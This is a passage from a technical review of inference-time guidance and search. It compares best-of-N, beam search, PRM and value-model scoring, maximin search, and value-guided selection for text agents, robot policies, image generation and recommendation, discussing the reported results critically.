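That task was one of the bad cases. Across all 60 tasks, going from 1 to 75 candidates still helped a little with the flawed simulator, raising safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%. An accurate simulator raised it to 49.8%. The simulator's flaws had a larger effect on violations. The share of runs with a violation fell from 10.3% to 4.5% with the accurate simulator, but only to 9.1% with the flawed one.

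Soft selection extends easily to repeated choices. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that reward-augmented decoding already applies a similar idea to single tokens. Khattar and colleagues tried different soft settings on the robot, and no single setting was best for every kind of simulator error. The best setting for each kind raised safe completion by just over four percentage points in two cases and by about one in the third.

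The other remedies need more work before they can guide generation from a prefix. HedgeTune would need the true values of prefixes, which take roll-outs to estimate, and it would need new values once earlier choices change which prefixes appear. A familiarity penalty would have to be trained to recognize normal unfinished text. Wachi and colleagues' theorems assume that candidates are finished and independent, and they explicitly exclude beam search and other stepwise methods.

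## Pruning on unreliable early scores

Best-of-N selects once, after every candidate is complete, while a search over prefixes selects after every block. Its first selections are made when the scorer has the least text to judge, and the search can't recover a prefix it has dropped. If each selection keeps at least one good prefix 97% of the time, a good prefix survives ten selections about 74% of the time and thirty selections about 40% of the time. To outperform best-of-N, search must gain more by concentrating computation on good prefixes than it loses by dropping some of them, and in several comparisons it has failed to do so.

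A larger budget doesn't always help. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves guarantees for beam search on the assumption that the generator already gives the opening of the best solution a higher probability than competing openings. Where the generator prefers a wrong opening, pruning can permanently remove the best solution, and best-of-N or majority voting may then do better. Beam search can fail even with exact scores. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which it uses exact exponential values and still drops every prefix with the right first token by the halfway point, unless the number of prefixes it keeps grows exponentially with length. An exponential value averages over endings, whereas beam search looks for the single best one.

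### A test on 23 problem sets

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared best-of-8 with several kinds of search on 23 sets of mathematics problems. The generator was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the scorer was the PRM that Zhang and colleagues released for the same model family. Beam search kept four prefixes and sampled six next steps for each.

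| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% | 82 |
| Majority vote over 8 | 71.4% | 82 |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% | 56 |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% | 187 |
| Beam search, latest score | 71.8% | 202 |
| Beam search, cumulative score | 71.9% | 210 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 |

No search method had a higher average than best-of-8, even though beam search generated about two and a half times as much text. The small differences between best-of-8 and the two beam searches were not statistically significant (p = 0.13 and 0.19), but greedy search, which keeps only one prefix, was significantly worse.

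The average for tree search is misleading because of one set, MMLU-STEM, where tree search scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. That gap looks more like a technical fault than a weakness of search. Without that set, tree search averages 73.0% and best-of-8 averages 72.6%. Tree search still generated eleven times as much text. It ran its branches to the end and used only the scores of finished solutions, so these results don't really test early scores.

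At least one of the eight independent solutions was correct on 79.8% of problems. The PRM therefore missed a correct solution on about 7% of problems even when it could score all eight in full.

Cinquin and colleagues attribute search's poor performance largely to unreliable early scores. The correlation between a prefix's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. The correlation was generally lower on problem sets other than GSM8K and MATH, which supplied the PRM's training problems.

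Some of the fall in correlation is unavoidable, because even a perfect forecast correlates less with the outcome before the generator has made the choices that decide it. The early figure also comes from longer-than-average solutions, probably for hard problems, since the average solution had only 9.7 steps and these prefixes are ten steps from the end. The measurement shows that early scores are less informative, which is enough to make pruning risky, but it doesn't show how much a better PRM could improve them.

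These results all come from one generator and one PRM. Cinquin and colleagues expect other PRMs with the same weaknesses to behave similarly, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

### More search, fewer problems solved

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, varied the amount of search. They used 7-billion-parameter Mistral and DeepSeekMath generators. For each generator, they trained a value model on its own labelled solutions and a PRM on the *Math-Shepherd* data. Beam search generated eight continuations of each prefix it kept. They compared the share of problems for which beam search produced at least one correct finished solution with the share for the same number of independent solutions.

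Search beat independent sampling at first but fell behind as the number of finished solutions grew. On GSM8K, PRM-guided search led by more than 20 points with one solution, had lost its lead by the time there were 16 solutions, and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, search with the value model was already behind at 4 solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32. The table breaks down the MATH results for DeepSeekMath by difficulty. Each figure is the share for search minus the share for independent sampling, in percentage points.

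| Problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, no such problems in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

With the value model, the deficit at 32 solutions grows steadily with problem difficulty, and it grows further when the training data leaves out the hardest level. This weakens the case for search, which is most appealing on hard problems because independent sampling rarely solves them.

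To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues completed each candidate prefix 16 times (4 times on GSM8K) and called a prefix valid if any completion reached the right answer. They attributed 77% to 89% of the failed searches with the value model to selection, because at some step the search had valid candidates but kept none of them. In the other failures, the generator produced no valid candidate at some step.

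One remedy they tried was to draw eight of the 64 prefixes at random, favoring those with higher scores, instead of keeping the top eight. This kept a valid prefix more often on every test. At the highest temperature they tried, the draw must have been close to uniform, because the value model was trained on labels of 0 and 1. Even so, the share of steps that kept a valid prefix rose by 6.1 points on MATH and 11.2 on the unfamiliar level-5 problems. The top eight were probably near-copies with the same mistake, since an almost random choice did better.

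The measure favours variety because it counts a problem as solved if any of 32 solutions is right. That makes sense when a program can check each solution exactly, as with formal proofs, but it is a poor guide to the accuracy of a system that has to return one answer. However, search also had an advantage in the comparison, since it generated roughly eight times as much text per finished solution.

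### Adding uncertainty to the value model

A follow-up, *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025), replaced the single score with a range of plausible scores. It added ten components to the value model's last layer, each with some fixed random weights and some adjustable ones. Training adjusts the other weights to cancel the random ones, but only for prefixes similar to the training data, so the components disagree on unfamiliar prefixes.

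To choose a prefix, the program draws a random mixture of the components, scores every candidate with it, and keeps the one with the highest score. It repeats this with new mixtures until it has enough different prefixes. A prefix with a mediocre average score but a wide range therefore has some chance of being kept. The table shows the share of GSM8K problems with at least one correct solution, using the Mistral generator.

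| Finished solutions | Independent sampling | Search, ordinary value model | Search, uncertainty-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9% | 75.4% | 67.8% |
| 8 | 84.7% | 84.0% | 87.5% |
| 16 | 90.8% | 85.8% | 90.5% |

With 16 solutions, the new method only matches independent sampling, which generates far less text. With one solution, it is worse than the ordinary value model, as expected, because a random choice does more harm when only one prefix survives. The researchers report that using uncertainty did not help on MATH because the value model's predictions were too poor.

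It isn't clear how much of the GSM8K gain comes from the learned uncertainty. Adding one standard deviation to each average score, a common way to favour uncertain options, did worse than ignoring uncertainty. The ablations don't include the obvious control, the ordinary value model with random draws, which had already helped in the earlier study.

### The extreme-value argument

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, give a mathematical account of these failures. They call a prefix viable if it can still lead to the right answer, and write its score as

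$$\hat V = V + b + \varepsilon$$

where $V$ is the true value, $b$ is a systematic error of limited size, and $\varepsilon$ is normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, independent for each candidate. They assume that both kinds of error are largest at the start of a solution and never grow.

Suppose a pool contains $N_+$ viable and $N_-$ non-viable prefixes, and let $\Gamma$ be the largest lead, before noise, of any viable prefix over any non-viable one. If the program keeps only the highest-scoring prefix, the chance that it keeps a non-viable one is at least

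$$\Phi(a)^{N_+}\left[1-\Phi\!\left(a+\frac{\Gamma}{\sigma}\right)^{N_-}\right]$$

for any number $a$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first factor is the chance that no viable prefix gets noise above $a\sigma$. The second is the chance that at least one non-viable prefix gets enough lucky noise to overtake them all. The search stays on track only if it avoids this at every step, so the risks compound with depth.

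Suppose one of eight prefixes is viable, and its score is on average two standard deviations higher than the others'. If the program keeps only the top-scoring prefix, it loses the viable one at least 12% of the time by the formula, and about 29% of the time by exact calculation. If it keeps the top four, it loses the viable one only about 3.5% of the time. This agrees with Cinquin and colleagues' finding that greedy search was significantly worse than best-of-8 but beam search was not.

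The effect of adding candidates depends on whether the number of viable prefixes grows with the pool. If the pool grows to 64 and still contains only one viable prefix, a wrong one gets the highest score about 62% of the time. If the viable share stays at one in eight, the failure rate falls to about 7%. The second case is closer to sampling from a fixed generator, and Joo and Klabjan assume a fixed chance of viability when they average over the generator's candidates. In that case, with normal noise and a fixed lead, a large enough pool makes the right choice almost certain. So independent noise can explain why pruning is risky, but it can't easily explain why Yu and colleagues saw no benefit, or even harm, from more candidates. Explaining their result requires errors that many prefixes share, such as a tendency to overrate a whole family of wrong approaches.

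The definition of "viable" is also too broad. Taken literally, it covers almost any unfinished prefix, because the next step could state the right answer. The argument needs a minimum probability of success, as in Yu and colleagues' test with 16 completions. The result then depends on how well the generator recovers from mistakes.

An earlier version of the argument, by Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, assumes exactly one correct candidate in a pool of $n$. With a lead of $\Delta$ for the correct candidate, they derive a largest useful pool of

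$$\hat n = 1 + e^{\Delta^2/2\sigma^2}$$

which is about 8 for a lead of two standard deviations. They expect search in a larger pool to do worse than a single sample, but this doesn't follow. The formula marks roughly where the best wrong score overtakes the correct one on average. In a pool of 64, the highest score is still right about 38% of the time, whereas a random pick is right once in 64.

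Their experiments do show how much the scorer matters. On 5,975 questions in ten subjects, beam search with the *Math-Shepherd* PRM raised the accuracy of three generators by 3.4, 6.2 and 8.9 points over a single sample. When the search instead favoured text to which the generator assigned high probability, accuracy changed by +0.1, −5.4 and −3.9 points. Standard errors of about 3 points leave some doubt about the two losses, but if they are real, the generators' probabilities must systematically favour wrong steps, because random noise alone can't make selection worse than chance.

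### Keeping prefixes that differ

Joo and Klabjan's remedy, *maximin search*, deals with shared errors. From the available candidates, it picks the set $S$ of a given size that maximises

$$\sum_{i\in S} s_i - B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j\in S} K_{ij}}$$

where $s_i$ is a prefix's score and $K_{ij}$ is the similarity between two prefixes, from 0 to 1, computed from the PRM's internal representations. The penalty is larger when the chosen prefixes resemble one another. Joo and Klabjan prove that it equals the largest possible total error of the chosen scores, if similar prefixes have similar errors and $B$ limits the size of the error function. The rule therefore maximises the lowest true total that is consistent with the scores, which explains the name.

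Suppose the program has to keep two of three prefixes, with scores of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.80. The first two are near-copies with a similarity of 0.95, and the third has a similarity of 0.1 to each. At $B = 0.5$, the near-copies have a combined value of $1.78 - 0.5\sqrt{3.9} \approx 0.79$, while the first and third have a combined value of $1.70 - 0.5\sqrt{2.2} \approx 0.96$, so the program keeps the more varied pair. It would keep the near-copies if $B$ were below about 0.16. Joo and Klabjan set a new $B$ at each selection based on how much the step scores vary within a solution, which they use as a rough guide to the scores' reliability.

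The remedy doesn't quite fit the theorem that motivates it. If the program keeps only one prefix, the penalty is the same for every candidate, so the rule reduces to greedy search. If the errors are independent, similarity between prefixes doesn't matter. Yu and colleagues' random draws support the rule better than the extreme-value argument does.

The tests covered 16 settings, combining two small generators, four sets of mathematics problems and budgets of 16 or 64 parallel solutions. The table shows the results on MATH500.

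| Generator and budget | Best-of-N | Beam search | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 16 | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 64 | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 16 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 64 | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

Joo and Klabjan report that maximin search outperformed the alternatives in 14 of the 16 settings and improved on ordinary PRM-guided beam search by 17% to 35% on average. Both claims overstate the results. Four of the 14 are ties. The percentages are relative gains, and AIME, with its 30 problems and very low scores, dominates them. With Phi-3.5-mini and a budget of 16, for example, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 4.4% to 8.9%, a relative gain of 102% but little more than one extra problem. Their results table also gives average relative gains of 28%, 3%, 26% and 9% for the four combinations of generator and budget,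 two of which are below the reported range. In percentage points, maximin search beat ordinary beam search by about 2.1 on average across the 16 settings, and best-of-N by about 1.4.

That is still a useful improvement for a method that needs no training and added only 0.27% to the running time. Maximin search was also less sensitive to added noise. On 100 MATH500 problems, independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 lowered its accuracy by 1.4% in relative terms, compared with 12.7% for ordinary beam search. The penalty isn't designed for independent noise, so variety itself may explain most of the benefit. A comparison with random draws, or with several separate searches, would help settle this.

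### Why search wins in other studies

Some of the positive results come from comparisons with a weak baseline. Dalal and colleagues compared beam search, which considered up to 16 candidates at each step, with a single sample, so their gains don't show that beam search would beat best-of-N. The evidence for Value-Guided Search is stronger, because Wang and colleagues found that it outperformed weighted voting at the same budget.

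Their method differed from Cinquin and colleagues' in three main ways. It selected after every 4,096 tokens instead of every step, its value model was trained on completions from the generator it steered, and it chose the final answer by a weighted vote. The table separates these differences as far as the published results allow.

| Study and scorer | Selection after | Final answer | Effect of search |
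|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, own value model | 4,096 tokens | Weighted vote | +2.5 points |
| Wang and colleagues, own value model | 4,096 tokens | Highest score | No clear gain |
| Wang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues' PRM | 4,096 tokens | Weighted vote | +0.4 points |
| Cinquin and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues' PRM | One step | Highest score | −0.8 to −0.9 points |

Much of the conflict disappears in the second row, where Wang and colleagues returned the highest-scoring solution and found what Cinquin and colleagues found, even with long blocks and a value model trained for the generator. A vote probably helps because errors in individual scores partly cancel when many solutions share an answer, whereas the highest-scoring solution is often one that the scorer overrates. A vote isn't enough by itself, because most of the gain also disappears in the third row, where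 the PRM had not been trained on long reasoning traces.

The evidence on block length is more limited. Longer blocks give the program fewer chances to drop a good prefix, and Wang and colleagues found that 4,096-token blocks worked best. But they tested block length on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024, and long blocks did little to improve search with the PRM. That PRM may have been at a disadvantage because it had learned to score complete steps, and a 4,096-token block can end partway through one.

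Training a scorer on the generator's own text doesn't guarantee success either. Yu and colleagues trained their value models this way, and search still fell behind. This is partly because of how they measured success, since a group of similar solutions can win a vote but covers fewer problems than a varied group. Pruning needs a scorer that ranks competing prefixes accurately, and matching the generator closely is only one way to get one. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) points out that beam search compares both continuations of the same prefix and different solutions, so scores must be comparable in both cases. In beam-search tests by Gan and colleagues, changing only how the scorer was trained shifted accuracy by several points.

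Mudgal and colleagues found similar evidence outside mathematics. In their tests, blockwise selection did about as well as best-of-N on length, where the labels were exact, but worse on helpfulness and harmlessness, where the labels came from a learned reward model.

The best-supported explanation is therefore a combination of an accurate prefix scorer and a final vote, with block length as a plausible third factor. Golowich and colleagues' particle filtering doesn't fit this explanation neatly, because it mostly matched or beat best-of-32 while using Zhang and colleagues' PRM and returning the highest-scoring solution instead of taking a vote. Its random resampling keeps some low-scoring prefixes, which may have protected it from the PRM's early mistakes. None of these studies varied all three factors together. A good test would rerun Cinquin and colleagues' beam search with several block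 lengths, a scorer trained on the generator's own completions, and both ways of choosing the final answer, and compare it with best-of-N using the same number of tokens.

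## Agents, robots, images and recommendations

Most of the methods described so far would also work on outputs other than text, such as sequences of game commands, robot arm movements, parts of a picture or codes that stand for products.

| Application | One piece | How the generator makes it | What arrives before the next piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-game agent | One command | Token by token | The game's reply |
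| Robot arm | A short sequence of movements | Usually all at once, by refining random noise | New camera images |
| Picture | A batch of image tokens | All at once | Nothing |
| Recommendation | One code out of 256 | As a single token | Nothing |

Text agents and recommenders are autoregressive throughout. Most recent robot policies (the field's word for generators) produce all the movements in a sequence together, so they are autoregressive only from one sequence to the next. Such a policy has no next-token probabilities to reweight, but a program can still sample several sequences and choose among them.

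### Agents: choosing a command by its consequences

*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested guidance on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks such as cleaning a plate and putting it in a cabinet. The agent succeeds if it finishes within 40 commands, and intermediate steps earn no reward. The generator was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, partly trained with PPO, that writes a short response containing one command. The scorer was the value network, or critic, from the same PPO run, which estimates this generator's chance of success from the current state.

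At each step, the generator sampled four commands. The program tried each distinct command in a copy of the game, scored the resulting states with the critic, and carried out the highest-scoring command in the real game. This succeeded in 70.4% of games, compared with 56.9% for a majority vote among the four commands and 54.4% for a single sampled command. Recognising a winning move explains little of the gain over majority voting, since a rule that took any command that immediately finished the task, and otherwise voted, succeeded in only 59.5% of games.

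In a separate test, the same critic appeared barely better than guessing. Gao and colleagues took random states, carried out each candidate command, and had the generator finish the game three times from each result. In 195 pairs of commands, one command led to more successes than the other, and the critic scored that command higher in only 57% of those pairs.

Part of the explanation is that three attempts are too few to show which command is better. If the true chances of success are 60% and 50%, even a perfect critic would agree with the measured order only about 63% of the time. The critic was also more reliable when its scores were further apart. It was right on 53% of pairs in the half with the smallest score gaps, and on 71% in the quarter with the largest. It correctly ranked 11 of the 12 pairs in which one command succeeded all three times and the other never did.

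A critic can therefore be wrong often and still help a lot. Suppose that in nine out of ten choices between two commands, the better command adds one percentage point to the chance of success, and the critic picks it 53% of the time. In the tenth choice, the better command adds 50 points, and the critic picks it 11 times in 12. The critic is right in only 57% of choices overall, but compared with picking at random, it adds an average of about two points per choice, almost all from the tenth choice. Over a game with many choices, these gains can add up to a large improvement.

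Outside a simulation, an agent usually can't try a command and take it back. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a world model, which predicts the game's reply to a command, and scored the predicted states instead. This kept most of the gain, with a success rate of 66.4%. The world model predicted 99.7% of replies exactly when they followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% when they revealed new objects. Its guesses about hidden objects were still better than chance. However, 44% of its training examples came from trying unchosen commands in copies of the game, which a real agent couldn't do.

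The gain in percentage points shrinks as the generator improves. After 24 rounds of training, choosing by the real next state raised one generator's success rate from 68.9% to 74.6%. After 55 rounds, it raised the rate from 89.8% to 94.0%. But the share of failures it prevented rose from 18% to 41%, and the other two generators in this test show the same pattern.

Agents that call software tools need scorers trained for that purpose. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) collected 984 choices between a correct tool call and a plausible wrong one. Many open language models and PRMs trained for mathematics or web browsing averaged below 55% accuracy. Such a score is worse here than in the ALFWorld test, because one option in each pair is clearly better. PRMs trained on tool use did much better, although two of the three lost accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of task.

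### Robots: choosing among short movements

*Steering Your Generalists* (Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues, 2024) introduced value-guided policy steering (V-GPS) for general-purpose robot policies. These policies often attempt the right action but execute it imprecisely. Octo, for example, gripped a slippery toy pepper at the wrong point and dropped a mushroom before reaching the target cloth. Sampling the same policy again can give a slightly different grip, so V-GPS samples several actions and scores each one given the camera image and the instruction. It then executes either the highest-scoring action or one drawn by soft best-of-N.

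The scorer learned from about 175,000 recorded episodes, with the last three steps of each counted as success. It estimates how well the best behaviour supported by the recordings would do, rather than how well the frozen policy would finish, and its training lowers the scores of unfamiliar actions. One scorer could therefore serve five policies, including some that generate actions as tokens and some that generate them by refining noise. Nakamoto and colleagues report an 82% improvement, presumably relative, on real-robot tasks.

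More recent systems score the predicted result of a movement instead of the movement itself. *RynnValue* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a scorer to predict from a camera image how many seconds remain until the task is complete. The labels come from timestamps, so an image recorded 12 seconds before completion gets the label 12. The scorer could therefore train on more than 7,000 hours of recordings from robots, simulators and people without any ratings. It can learn to rely on an image's position in the sequence and ignore what the image shows, so Huang and colleagues shuffled the images during training. Without shuffling, agreement between the scorer's ranking of test recordings and their true quality fell from 0.704 to 0.159, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

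During guidance, the frozen policy generated four candidate sequences of 16 movements, each with a short video of its predicted result. The program executed the sequence with the largest predicted drop in remaining time. Average success on two tasks, putting bread in a basket and serving a steak with a spatula, rose from 67.5% to 80.0%. With 20 trials per task, this is a rise from 27 to 32 successes out of 40, which could be due to chance. An earlier scorer reached 72.5% in the same set-up.

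Each guided decision took about 1.44 seconds, compared with 0.15 without guidance. Scoring took 0.33 seconds, and generating the candidates and their videos took most of the rest. The 16 movements took 0.53 seconds, so the guided robot spent more time waiting than moving. With two candidates, a decision took about 0.8 seconds.

In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a program samples 100 movement sequences and keeps five that differ widely from one another. A separate video model predicts how each of the five would end, and a critic compares the predicted final images in pairs. The program executes the sequence that wins the most comparisons.

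The critic learned from successful and failed attempts that began with the same arrangement of objects, because a gripper one millimetre out of place can ruin an attempt while looking almost right. Given two images from a kitchen simulator, the critic picked the one showing more progress 93.6% of the time, compared with 54.7% for Google's Gemini 3. The table shows successes in 50 trials with a real arm.

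| Task | No guidance | Critic trained on successes and failures | Critic trained on successes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack a cup on a block | 23 | 32 | not tested |
| Pick up a Lego brick | 11 | 16 | 12 |
| Put the brick in a bowl | 6 | 8 | 6 |

The critic that had never learned from failures was almost useless, although the two Lego comparisons used small samples. For each decision, generating the five videos took about 25 seconds on eight Nvidia A100 processors and comparing them took another second, which is far too slow for most practical uses.

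The video model also introduces new errors, as it sometimes showed the gripper holding the brick when the real grasp failed. Choosing the best-looking result favours these errors, much as repeated selection exploited a flawed simulator in the robot experiments by Khattar and colleagues.

In tests on 18 simulated tasks, the simulator supplied the outcomes, which removed this problem. Average success rose from 43.6% to 49.5%, but success fell on five tasks, four of which involved picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. The success rate for moving an object from a sink to a counter fell from 88.8% to 75.7%. One possible reason is that selecting for variety brings in unusual movements, which may hurt when the policy's typical movement already works. Sudhakar and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

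### Nudging a movement while it forms

A robot's movements are continuous numbers, so guidance can also alter them slightly, which is impossible with a word. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Guided Action Flow*, steer a policy that turns noise into a sequence of 50 actions in ten steps. At each step, the policy computes a velocity $v$, the direction in which to change the noisy sequence. The program estimates the finished sequence and computes the gradient $g$ of the critic's score, which points towards small changes that would raise it. It then uses

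$$v_{\text{guided}} = v - \frac{\mathrm{clip}(g,\,1)}{\beta}$$

where clipping limits the length of the gradient to 1 and $\beta$ was 2. The sign is negative because this sampler runs backwards in time, from noise to action.

The program generates only one sequence, so it doesn't rely on sampling a good candidate by chance. Unlike V-GPS, it needs access to the policy's internal steps. The critic has 2.7 million parameters, compared with the policy's 450 million, and was trained on only 40 attempts per task. Success across six tasks rose from 60.0% to 82.5%, with 240 trials for each method. With changed lighting or an extra object in the scene, success rose from 34.2% to 49.2%.

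Guidance changed the policy's actions by only 3% to 5% of the typical difference between two of its own samples. When Yang and colleagues replaced the gradient with a random direction of the same length, success on three tasks fell 13.3 points below the unguided policy. This is a surprisingly large drop for such small changes. The random changes may make the movement jerky, whereas the policy's own samples probably differ more smoothly.

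Like other learned scorers, the critic was less accurate early in an attempt. On the task of putting a bottle in a box, it had a 66.4% chance of scoring a successful attempt above a failed one in the first part of the attempt, and a 99.7% chance in the last part.

### Images: waiting until there is something to judge

*Can We Generate Images with CoT?* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied step-by-step scoring to Show-o, which represents a picture as a grid of tokens. Show-o fills in many positions at each step based on the tokens it has already chosen, so it is autoregressive across steps but not within a step. At any step, a scorer can judge a preview made from the unfinished grid.

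Choosing among finished images helped considerably, but scoring every preview helped very little, because the useful scores come from the middle of generation. Early previews are blurry, whereas the words in an unfinished sentence are already in their final form. If the prompt asks for three red cups, an early preview may show only a reddish smear, so the scorer can't count the cups. Late previews are sharp, but those of different candidates often look so similar that the scorer can't separate them.

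The Potential Assessment Reward Model (PARM) finds this point by making three separate judgements:

1. Is the preview clear enough to judge? If not, generation continues and the preview gets no score.
2. Could this clear preview lead to a good final image? If not, the program drops the candidate.
3. Which of the remaining finished images is best?

Scoring can therefore start at different points for different candidates. A perfect value model wouldn't need the clarity check, because it would score a blurry preview by the average quality of the images that might follow. A real scorer may give a low score because of the blur, or return an almost arbitrary number. Waiting for a clear preview is safer, but it uses computation on candidates that later prove poor.

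PARM beat both final-image scoring and ordinary step-by-step scoring. Guo and colleagues report a total gain of 24% on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether a picture contains the requested objects with the right attributes. But that figure combines PARM with DPO training of the generator, so it doesn't measure guidance alone. An extended version, PARM++, also describes what is wrong with a finished image and has the generator correct it, which added another 4%. A later system, *Visual-CoG* (2025), also scores intermediate stages, but uses the scores to train the generator.

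### Recommendations: outputs three codes long

Some recommendation systems represent each item as a short sequence of codes and train a generator to predict the codes of the next item a user will choose. Ordinary beam search favours items that are popular or resemble the user's past choices, and it can discard a valuable item at its first code.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation*, add a small scoring head to the generator. The head takes in two sets of internal values that the generator has already computed for the prefix, along with the candidate code and a summary of the earlier codes. It returns the probability $r$ of a desired response, such as a click. Its training data are records of what users did. Each code of an item gets the same final label, and the scoring loss never changes the generator's weights. Beam search then ranks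 each candidate code $j$ by

$$\log P(j) + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{r}{1-r}$$

For $\beta = 1$ and rare clicks, this weight is close to $r$, the exact weight for restricting the output to items that the user will click. If two codes lead to clicks 5% and 2.5% of the time, the exact weights differ by a factor of 2 and the weights above by a factor of 2.05. At 80% and 40%, the factors are 2 and 6.

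Unlike the weights in particle filtering, the formula doesn't divide by the value of the previous prefix, so a beam search that adds up scores across codes would count the same expected click several times. This would be a serious flaw in an output of thousands of tokens, but the items in the public data sets have only three codes, and tuning $\beta$ can partly compensate.

Short outputs suit guidance in other ways too. The scorer has little left to forecast, because even the first code is only two choices from the end. Each label covers only three positions. Errors also accumulate over fewer steps. If scores are within 10% of the truth, the bound for tokenwise sampling limits the total error to 0.57 nats over three codes, compared with about 1,900 nats over 10,000 tokens. Users supply the labels by clicking or not clicking, but only for items that the platform chose to show.

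Computation is still a concern, because a recommendation has to appear almost at once. Scoring every beam's candidates before merging them gave the best results but was slow. Merging by probability first was faster, but it could lose valuable items before the head scored them. Yang and colleagues used full scoring for the first code, when there is only one prefix to extend, and merged by probability first for later codes. This combination gave results close to those of full scoring and took about as long as merging first.

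On three public sets of Amazon reviews, guidance put the correct next item in the top ten more often than any other method tested. On sports products, it did so 4.95% of the time, compared with 4.44% for the next best method. The reward in these tests was also based on the correct next item, so the results show that the head improves prediction, but not that it can steer towards a different goal.

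Tests on data from Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, used a ranking model to predict how viewers would respond. Guiding towards clicks raised the predicted click rate by 3.23%. Guiding towards gifts, which viewers send to live streamers, raised predicted gifts by 5.66% but lowered predicted clicks by 0.62%. In a two-week live test, Yang and colleagues found that click guidance increased the actual click rate by 0.392% and the time spent watching live streams by 0.689%.

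## Steering compared with retraining

Guided decoding and retraining often optimize the same objective, reward minus a KL penalty. Retraining changes the generator's weights, while guided decoding has to steer every new output. A fair comparison would use the same generator, reward and amount of computation for both methods. Few studies have done this, and the most detailed results for tokenwise guidance in mathematics include no retrained generator.

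### Small scorers on large generators

Those results come from Zhou and colleagues, who used a 1-billion-parameter scorer to steer 8-billion-parameter Llama generators at a temperature of 0.1. The table shows accuracy with a single attempt per problem, then the KL divergence (in nats) from the unsteered generator. "Expected reward" is the Controlled Decoding rule.

| Generator and test | Unsteered | Expected reward | Q-sharp | KL, expected reward | KL, Q-sharp |
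|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3, MATH500 | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH500 | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

The two rules differ more in KL divergence than in accuracy. The expected-reward rule was also harder to tune. On validation problems, stronger guidance raised its divergence so quickly that accuracy eventually fell below the unsteered generator's.

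Q-sharp is still far from perfect guidance. With exact values, guidance at a temperature of 0.1 would solve nearly every problem that the generator solves at least 5% of the time. In principle, raising average accuracy from 69.1% to 78.4% could take as little as 0.02 nats of divergence, but the measured divergence was 2.65 nats. Most of it therefore changed the text without making the answer more likely to be right.

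Voting over eight solutions improves accuracy more than steering a single solution. On GSM8K, a plain majority vote over eight unsteered Llama 3 solutions reached 85.8%, compared with 78.4% for one steered solution. Using the scorer to weight the votes raised accuracy to 88.5%. Steering adds only about one percentage point to this weighted vote. Steering the eight solutions raised accuracy to 89.2% on GSM8K, and from 59.2% to 60.6% for Llama 3.1 on MATH500.

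A scorer of the same size raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on MATH500 from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a 3-billion-parameter scorer raised it to 64.1%. With the older Llama 3 70B, the gains were 0.8 and 1.1 points, and accuracy with majority voting fell very slightly. One point on this test is five problems, so I would not rely on the smaller differences.

Zhou and colleagues suggest Llama 3.1 8B as a low-resource alternative to the 70B model. Eight guided attempts by the 8B model, followed by a vote, reached 60.1%, about the same as one unguided attempt by the 70B model. The 8B model and its scorer need roughly an eighth of the memory for weights. But if the scorer rates 20 candidates per token, the eight attempts take about three times as much arithmetic as the single 70B attempt.

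### A shortcut that retraining left in place

Zhou and colleagues compared guidance with retraining on a puzzle called the star graph. Several paths of equal length lead out from a central node. The generator gets a list of all the links and the node at the end of one path, and must write out the path from the centre to that node. Only the first step is hard, because after that each node has a single onward link, which the generator can copy from the list. Ordinary next-token training teaches it to copy these links but not to choose the correct first step, so with five paths it is right 20% of the time.

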